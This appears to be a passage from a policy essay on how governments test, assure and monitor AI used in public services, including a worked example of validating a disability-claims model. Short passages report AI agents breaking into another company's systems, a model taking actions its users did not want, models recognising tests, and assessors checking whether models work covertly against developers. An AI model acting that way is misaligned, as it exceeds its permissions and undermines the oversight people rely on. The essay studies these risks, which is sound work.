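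The government's testing framework for the public sector is unusual in giving a number. It suggests, as an illustration, a threshold where reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. How demanding this is depends on the sample size. A tool whose outputs are acceptable 70% of the time would pass about one test in nine if reviewers looked at 20 outputs, but fewer than one in a thousand if they looked at 200.

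The result also depends on what reviewers count as acceptable. In the larger test of Consult, reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged on 73% of replies. Consult fails the 80% test if any edit makes an output unacceptable, but it might pass easily if reviewers accept an output with one missing theme. An 80% threshold would be far too easy for a fraud score, because software that never flagged anyone would pass wherever fraud is rare.

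Some of the other British advice is more demanding. The framework recommends testing whether non-technical users can spot invented or biased answers. Many of the caseworkers in the SNAP experiment would probably have failed such a test. A guide by six national audit offices, including Britain's, recommends running the same prompt several times. But the law usually doesn't require agencies to take these steps.

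| | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main form | Binding law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Instructions to federal agencies, with practices due by April 2026 | Mostly guidance |
| Who tests | Mainly the provider | The agency, sometimes through the supplier | The public body |
| Who checks | The provider itself for most listed uses; authorities supervise | A reviewer inside the agency; OMB can ask for records | Usually the body's own approval process |
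| If the evidence is missing or inadequate | Authorities can order withdrawal; each member state decides how far to fine its public bodies | The agency must stop the use, unless it has a waiver | Seldom specified for a failed check |

Member states control fines under the AI Act, so a government could penalise a company for breaking it but decide not to fine its own welfare agency for the same breach. The agency might still face an order to stop using the system.

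### Who chooses the pass mark

Yorke analysed 37 documents that set out requirements for AI, 19 from UK public bodies and 18 from EU institutions. The UK and EU bodies both expect organisations to test AI before use, monitor it and have people review its output where the stakes are high. They largely leave providers and public bodies to decide what to measure and what result is good enough.

The documents are patchier on the details that would let an outsider interpret a test. Yorke looked for five of them:

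- whether answers change when the system runs again
- whether different set-ups make the same errors
- which cases the evaluator excluded
- how the system selects outputs for human review
- whether the overall conclusions hold under another set-up

The documents cover some of these checks. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to perform consistently. But no passage that Yorke cites specifically covers the effect of excluding disputed cases. In Yorke's experiment, excluding them raised reported accuracy by more than nine points.

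The best argument for leaving these choices open is that uses differ. A rule requiring 95% accuracy everywhere would rule out Consult, since human reviewers gave identical themes to only 65% of replies. The same rule would let a department that decides a million benefit claims a year get 50,000 wrong. Staff who know the task are better placed than a legislator to choose a suitable measure. Yorke draws on research into management-based regulation, in which the law requires organisations to develop controls but lets them decide the details. Coglianese and Crum, whom Yorke cites, argue that this approach suits AI systems with many uses, provided regulators have enough expertise and keep examining the results.

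That proviso is often hard to meet. An organisation that chooses the measure and the threshold, and then judges its own result, can pass a weak system without breaking any rule or being dishonest, because several reasonable measures are usually available and one of them will make the system look best. The variety of uses is a good reason not to set one threshold for every agency, but each agency should still disclose its threshold and its reasons for choosing it.

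The contrast between the British and EU documents is less certain. Yorke compares national guidance with EU-wide law and leaves out the member states' own guidance, which may be closer to Britain's. Yorke also used AI tools to help code the documents, and checked every entry against the originals but doesn't report how often a second person would have agreed. The finding that organisations choose their own thresholds doesn't depend much on the coding, since anyone can see that Article 9 contains no figure.

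### Missing records at the US tax agency

In an early test of whether agencies follow the American rules, the Treasury's inspector general for tax reviewed five high-impact systems that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to help select its workload. Two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). The IRS had assessed the other three, but under guidance that predated M-25-21. Four of the five had no records of data-quality testing.

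IRS staff told the inspectors that they had checked the data and found it fit for use. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that managers had not made it a priority to document or standardise these checks. The staff may well be right, but nobody else can repeat an unrecorded check or find out what it missed, and the people who made it may leave. A record would also have been useful because all five systems draw on a data warehouse whose internal web page advises users not to use it instead of the original systems for operational decisions.

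In September 2026 the IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November, seven months after OMB's deadline. It had introduced standard data-quality checks in July. Its promise to assess systems "currently deployed" suggests that it expected to keep them running in the meantime. Unless the agency had granted waivers, this is hard to reconcile with the duty to stop uses that do not comply.

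There is a practical case for leniency. If the IRS switched off a model that selects returns for audit, it would have to select them another way, and might burden a larger number of honest taxpayers while it wrote the missing document. But if shutdown is the main penalty and seems too harsh for missing paperwork, agencies have little reason to fear it.

Five systems from one area of work cannot show how often the IRS breaks the rules, let alone how often the whole government does. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, and ExecutiveGov gives 225 for that December. Some of the increase may come from better record-keeping, since GAO found the earlier inventory incomplete. Only high-impact uses need an impact assessment, and the IRS did not have to report 65 of the 126 publicly because they were too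 sensitive or were research projects.

Agencies also need staff to carry out their written policies. The IRS's AI policy calls for an independent review of every high-impact use. But FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* (2026) reports that the research unit that oversees the data warehouse and compiles the AI inventory has lost 63 employees who worked on AI full- or part-time. Officials also told GAO that a smaller enforcement staff would carry out fewer audits and produce less data for training models. Fewer audits would also leave the agency with fewer known outcomes for testing those models.

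### What suppliers disclose

Roughly 80% of the IRS's AI uses in June 2025 involved contractors, so companies have to supply much of the evidence. In an earlier study, Brauneis and Goodman sent records requests to 42 American agencies and found that governments consistently lacked basic information about their systems, such as what training data the developers had used.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines one attempt to fix this. The GovAI Coalition, a network of over 600 mostly state and local public bodies in the US, publishes a factsheet with 23 open-ended questions about a system's design, data, testing and oversight. Completing it is voluntary for suppliers, except those that want to join the coalition. The study draws on 39 completed factsheets and interviews with 9 people from suppliers and 10 from public bodies.

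The factsheets often lacked the detail about design and testing that agencies need to assess a system. Many suppliers treated them as marketing or a low-risk formality, while agencies wanted to use them to evaluate risk. The coalition's review mainly checks whether a factsheet is complete, not whether its claims are accurate, so a supplier could answer all 23 questions without giving a usable error rate.

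Kuehnert and colleagues found that companies worry about legal liability, competitors and how readers will interpret their answers, so a vague answer does not prove that a supplier has something to hide. The factsheets can still help by giving an agency a starting point for asking for more. The study covers a single form, and the researchers judged the answers as experts in AI evaluation. A typical purchasing officer would probably find it harder to notice what was missing.

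Publishing the factsheets makes some of these worries worse. A company that reports a 15% error rate gives its rivals a figure to use against it, which it could avoid by writing "industry-leading accuracy" instead. Suppliers might disclose more in confidence, but claimants and journalists would then see less. An agency could ask for a detailed confidential version as well as the public one, and refuse to buy from companies that won't provide it. A small city may lack the bargaining power to insist, or staff who could interpret the answers.

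## What would justify relying on such a system

Completing every required form may not tell an agency whether to rely on a system, because someone must also argue that the evidence in the forms supports the intended use. Engineers in dangerous industries write this argument down as an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and their use has since spread to the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety.

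### Claims, arguments and doubts

An assurance case starts with a claim about a stated use of a system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends that the claim specify the system's version, tasks and operating conditions, who has authority over it and how much risk is acceptable. For a benefits office, the claim might be that version 3 of a model, advising trained officials on new applications from adults under the current rules, leads to no more wrongful refusals than those officials make without it. "The model is 93% accurate" is too vague, because it leaves out whose cases, under which rules and with what consequences.

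The agency also has to decide what counts as the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the parts they are responsible for. If the boundary is too narrow, they overlook risks, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for things they cannot control. For an advisory model, the boundary should include the officials who read the advice, because the same advice can do good or harm depending on how they use it.

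Evidence supports a claim only if an argument connects the two. If a model does well on 9,600 old files, the argument is the reason to expect similar results on next year's files. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI safety case for supporting its claim of no risk from new kinds of cyberattack with evidence but no connecting argument.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are doubts that would invalidate the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a run of wrongful refusals for people with epilepsy. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the people who labelled the test files having already seen the model's answers. An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is sound. For example, the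 labels may be correct, but the files may predate a change in the law.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that people who argue for relying on a system record why they dismissed each doubt, so that reviewers can check their reasoning. It also warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to make a case look rigorous. If a case depends on ten independent claims, and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

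Adding more tests may not help much if they share a weakness, such as relying on the same outdated files. The second test is then likely to miss what the first one missed, just as similar models in a majority vote are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Safety cases for AI so far

AI developers have borrowed the method since about 2024, mainly to argue that a new model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues object that these cases usually start too late. Aircraft are safe because engineers designed them to reduce the risk of a crash, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A case written after development can become "paper safety", a document that justifies what the organisation has already decided to do. An agency that buys a finished model cannot change how the developer trained it, but it can start its own case before it signs the contract.

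In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines include blocking thresholds for how often a model recognises that it is being tested, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitoring that can pause a training run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and not the use of the finished model.

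By November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to customers (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Neither post is a safety case that an outsider could check. But that month OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

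Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that the method can work yet for the most capable models. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model able to do great harm is safe, so reviewers will rely on loose judgement while companies press to continue. He expects reviewers to end up approving dangerous work.

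This objection is weaker for a benefits tool, because its mistakes are common enough to count and staff can reverse many of them. The pressure remains, though, since a department that has announced savings will want its safety case to succeed. There is also little evidence that safety cases work. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three-quarters of British military aircraft had one in a standard notation, which shows that engineers can use the method on complex machines but not how many accidents it has prevented.

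### A worked example: the aim and the first tests

A hypothetical department decides 200,000 disability claims a year. A language model reads each file and recommends an award or a refusal, and an official decides. Half of the claimants are eligible. Without the model, officials wrongly refuse 10% of eligible claimants, or 10,000 people a year, and wrongly accept 5% of the rest, or 5,000.

The legislature has set the aim of paying everyone who meets the legal test and nobody else. The minister responsible for the scheme must decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful award. Suppose she publishes a ratio of four to one. The current 10,000 wrongful refusals and 5,000 wrongful awards then have a total weight of 4 × 10,000 + 5,000 = 45,000. A new process with 11,000 wrongful refusals and 1,000 wrongful awards would make 3,000 fewer errors, but their total weight would also be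 45,000, so by the minister's measure it would be no improvement. The ratio is for comparing processes and does not change who is entitled. No test can prove that four is the right number, but once it is public, claimants and members of parliament can challenge it.

The department next tests the model's accuracy by comparing its answers on past files with those of experienced assessors. Two assessors read each file without seeing the model's answer, and a third settles disagreements. Claimants' organisations see a sample of anonymised files and can dispute the assessors' answers before an independent panel.

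The pass mark is that the model wrongly recommends refusal for fewer than 10% of eligible claimants in each of five large groups. Suppose the true rate is 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate in one group is below 10%, and have an 80% chance of succeeding, the department needs

[(1.645√(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84√(0.07 × 0.93)) / 0.03]² ≈ 560

eligible claimants. For an 80% chance that all five groups pass, the 0.84 becomes 1.71 and the number rises to about 960 per group, or 4,800 in all. Since only half of claimants are eligible, the assessors must read about 9,600 files. At an hour per reading, the first two readings alone would occupy 12 people for a year.

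Some groups are too small for this test. If 1,000 people a year claim for a rare condition and about 500 of them are eligible, a full year of files falls well short of the 960 eligible claimants the test needs. Officials should decide those claims without the model's recommendation until the department has enough evidence.

A model can also agree with assessors and still be wrong. Suppose the assessors wrongly label 2% of eligible people as ineligible and the model makes the same mistakes. If the test showed an error rate of 7%, the true rate among eligible people would be 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.07, or nearly 9%.

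To test consistency, the department takes 1,000 different claims, reruns each with the wording changed but the facts kept, and counts how many recommendations change. If 12 or fewer change, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of change is below 2%. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass about four times in five. But with 200,000 claims a year, a 2% rate would mean 4,000 people whose recommendation depends on phrasing or chance. The department could therefore run every live claim three times and give officials no recommendation when the answers conflict. This would catch many unstable answers, but not errors the model makes every time.

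### Silent running and a pilot

In a silent run, the model assesses current claims, but the officials deciding them don't see its output. The test uses this year's claimants and rules, and little in the model's input distinguishes the test from real use. A three-month run would cover 50,000 claims. Suppose the model and the officials disagree on 5,000 of them. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the difference between their error rates depends only on the disagreements.

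Independent assessors re-decide a random 500 of the cases on which the model and the official disagreed. If the model is right on 280, the 95% interval for the share it gets right is about 52% to 60%, and the department can conclude that it makes fewer errors than officials do. The department must then apply the minister's weights for each type of error, because a model can be right more often and still cause more wrongful refusals. The assessors should also read 600 of the 45,000 cases on which the model and the official agreed. If six are wrong, about 450 claimants in the quarter received a wrong decision that comparing the model with officials would not have revealed.

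A silent run cannot show what officials will do with the advice, so the department needs a randomised pilot, in which chance decides whether the official sees a recommendation on each claim. The pilot needs about 3,200 eligible claimants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful refusals from 10% to 8%. That requires 12,800 claims altogether, all checked by assessors who do not know which group each claim is in.

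With this design, officials may carry habits from claims with advice to claims without it. The department could avoid this by assigning each official to only one group, but it would then need a larger sample, because claims decided by the same person tend to have similar results. If assessors check 20 eligible claims per official, and differences between officials account for 2% of the variation in results, the sample must be 1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38 times as large. Each group would then need about 220 officials.

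During the pilot, the department also plants 200 wrong recommendations to refuse, using the method adapted from the SNAP experiment. If officials catch at least 170, the department can be 95% confident that they catch at least 80% of errors like these. The table shows what would happen in two offices using the same model if it wrongly recommends refusal for 7% of eligible claimants.

| | Careful office | Careless office |
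|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations to refuse | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Share that officials catch | 80% | 20% |
| Wrongful refusals from missed errors | 1,400 | 5,600 |
| Right recommendations to award | 93,000 | 93,000 |
| Share that officials overturn | 2% | 5% |
| Wrongful refusals from overturned advice | 1,860 | 4,650 |
| Total wrongful refusals | 3,260 | 10,250 |

Wrongful refusals fall from 10,000 to a third of that number in the first office and rise slightly in the second. Even a successful pilot doesn't show whether officials will stay careful after two years with a tool that is usually right, or whether they will still be able to judge a file without it.

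If the pilot succeeds, the department should expand in steps. Suppose an unnoticed fault affects 1% of claims and takes four weeks to find. At full scale it would affect about 150 people, but only about 15 if the model advised on a tenth of claims. OpenAI's experience supports starting small. In July 2026 it reported that, during internal use, a model had taken actions its users did not want. OpenAI then replayed some of those sessions with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the bad actions. Replaying sessions is a good way to test a repair, but it covers only failures that have already happened.

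### Stopping, explaining and appealing

Once the model is in use, assessors re-decide 200 randomly chosen claims a week, of which about 100 come from eligible people. The department needs to decide in advance when to stop using the model. Suppose it accepts wrongful refusals for 8% of eligible people but not 12%. It starts a score at 1. For each eligible person in the sample, it multiplies the score by 0.12/0.08 = 1.5 if the model wrongly refused the claim, or by 0.88/0.92 = 0.957 if the model correctly awarded it. It stops using the model if the score reaches 20.

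If the true rate is 8% or lower, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks it. If the rate is 12% from the start, the score typically reaches 20 after about 310 eligible claimants, or three weeks. By then the model has contributed to about 240 extra wrongful refusals. After a long good spell, the score falls close to zero and would take months to recover, so the department should restart it every quarter and accept a new 5% risk of a false alarm each time. If the model is updated or the law changes, the department should also stop using the model until it has rerun the relevant tests.

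The department can follow the rule only if it has enough staff to decide claims without the model. If the model lets officials decide 20% more claims and the department cuts its workforce to match, switching the model off leaves about 640 claims undecided every week. Managers would then have a strong reason to find grounds for dismissing the alarm.

Random checks may also miss deliberate manipulation. According to Long, safety engineers usually assess intended use, not attacks. But advisers who help people with their claims will learn which phrases lead to an award, and claimants without advisers could lose out. The department could compare results for claims with and without professional help, although the two groups would differ in other ways.

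Each refusal letter should state which legal condition the claimant failed and on what evidence. If reviewers checked 300 letters against the files and found no invented evidence, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 1,000 such letters among 100,000 refusals. Software can easily confirm that every cited page exists, leaving reviewers to judge whether the page supports the reason. Reviewers can also delete the cited evidence and rerun the claim. If the model still recommends refusal, the stated reason may not have produced the recommendation.

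Appeals should go to someone who decides afresh without seeing the model's advice. Even so, appeals will not correct most errors. If the department wrongly refuses 8,000 people, 30% of them appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 1,920 of these decisions and leave 6,080 wrong. The department should therefore reopen a sample of about 500 unappealed refusals each year. If 30 of them turn out to be wrong, the share of all unappealed refusals that are wrong is probably between 4% and 8%.

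### Decisions that come once

Governments don't decide whether to go to war or close a country's schools often enough to provide any of these sample sizes. If a government faced one comparable decision every ten years, it would need 300 years of perfect advice to show that a model is wrong less than 10% of the time. Over that period, adversaries, viruses and technology would change, so the decisions would not be comparable.

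An agency can test parts of the advice. During a pandemic, a model might forecast the next week's hospital admissions in 100 regions each week, which gives 5,200 results a year. But if it misjudges how fast a new variant spreads, all 100 forecasts will be wrong together, so a year with three waves may provide closer to three independent tests than 5,200. Even with good forecasts, the decision to close schools still depends on how much harm to children's education is worth accepting to prevent infections.

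In Britain, safety engineers must reduce risks they cannot remove until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the burden of any further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest this principle as an answer to the problem that, if an AI catastrophe is bad enough, even a tiny probability of it seems to outweigh every benefit. However, the principle requires some estimate of how much a precaution lowers the risk, and nobody has such an estimate for a model that advises on nuclear war.

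If such a model added a one in 10,000 chance of a mistaken launch that would kill ten million people, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives each time a government used it. Almost no set of war games would reveal an error this rare, so an assurance case for such uses has to rest mainly on what the model cannot do. Engineers can check that it has no connection to weapons or orders. Officials can require a human team to reach its own view before seeing the model's, and require the facts behind any irreversible step to come from at least two sources that do not depend on the model.

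Refusing to use a model can be riskier than using it. In a nuclear crisis, taking time to confirm a warning is usually valuable. But in an epidemic where infections double every five days, waiting ten days for better evidence means four times as many infections. A government can reasonably let a model summarise studies or produce forecasts in a pandemic on weaker evidence than it would want in normal times, provided it chooses measures it can reverse and checks the forecasts against results as they arrive.

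### Use it now, or prepare first

Supporters of early use would say that the disability example requires too much testing. For its tests on past files, silent run and pilot, assessors would have to read about 23,500 files twice, a year's work for 28 people. If the model does cut wrongful refusals from 10% to 8%, each year of testing leaves 2,000 more eligible people wrongly refused. Supporters would also point out that the existing process never had to pass such a test.

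This argument is right about the harm of delay, but it holds only if the model helps. Suppose that a model used without a trial would either prevent 2,000 wrongful refusals a year or add 4,000. Using it immediately would be expected to reduce wrongful refusals only if the chance that it helps is above two-thirds. An agency can start sooner if it uses the model only to speed up clear awards and has officials handle every possible refusal without it. The worst likely result is then some wrongful payments. For a tool that sorts internal emails, a week of checks may be enough.

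Others think the agency should be assessed before the model. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in the Philippine education department that stalled although the technology looked promising. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs, so that schools can refer those who may need help. Data collection and early development took two months, but gaining access to more schools took over six more. The other looks for signs of learning difficulties in recordings of children reading aloud. It replaced an earlier project for which the necessary data did not exist. Reviewers would not approve its wider use unless there were limits on who could see a child's score and somewhere to refer the child.

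Their framework asks about five conditions:

- approvals, working practices and training that fit the system
- access to representative data
- qualified people to review and act on the output
- money beyond the pilot
- a settled legal basis

A gap may stop the project, limit it to a pilot, or only require monitoring. Legara and colleagues set no scores or thresholds, because two cases are too few to justify them.

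The questions are useful because an agency can often answer them with simple arithmetic. If the disability model leaves 10% of claims without a recommendation, and each of those claims takes an extra hour, the department needs 12 more officials. If it has not budgeted for them, it is not ready to use the model, however good the model is.

The evidence for the framework is still thin. Employees of the department under study wrote it, and they accept that independent teams need to test it elsewhere. They also claim that each of the five conditions is necessary, but two stalled projects cannot show this without examples of systems that succeeded or failed after launch. It is also unclear whether the delays protected children from a bad tool or deprived them of a good one. An agency could use "not ready" as an excuse for never changing, so a decision to wait should state which condition is missing,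 who will meet it and by when.

### Predictions that some people would rule out

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that better preparation will not be enough for some uses. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict what will happen to an individual and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They examined eight such uses, including scores for pretrial release and child welfare, and found the same seven problems in all of them.

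Several of the problems appear elsewhere in the evidence, such as changed populations, unequal errors between groups and outcomes that only roughly match what officials care about. Others are more fundamental. Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, and many events in people's lives are hard to predict by any method. People may change their behaviour to get a better score, and giving them a real chance to contest each decision uses up much of the saving that justified the system. Wang and colleagues conclude that redesign rarely removes these problems, and that developers should have to show that a system is legitimate before anyone uses it.

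This argument mostly doesn't apply to the disability model, because the model assesses whether a claimant meets a legal test now. It would apply if the department trained the model to predict who will return to work within a year and refused those people's claims. A claimant can challenge an assessment of present facts with a medical report, but a forecast is much harder to disprove, especially when the refusal itself may push the person back to work and make the forecast come true.

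The main reply to critics is that officials already make predictions. A judge who detains a defendant is guessing what the defendant will do, often less consistently than a scoring system would and with no record of the error rate. That is a good reason to compare the score with the judge, but both may still be too inaccurate to rely on. If neither can predict violence well, the law could allow detention only on specific evidence about the defendant's conduct, which would reduce the need for prediction.

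The case for a ban is weakest where a prediction is used to give people help rather than take something away. In the Allegheny County test, 25 of the model's top 100 tenants became homeless within a year. A lottery without predictions would have picked about two such tenants, so nearly all of the rent assistance would have gone to people who were going to keep a home anyway. But the test does not show that the money would have kept those 25 housed, since people at the highest risk may have problems that a rent payment cannot solve. The county could find out by giving part of the money by score and part by lottery, then comparing the share of people in each group who lose their homes.
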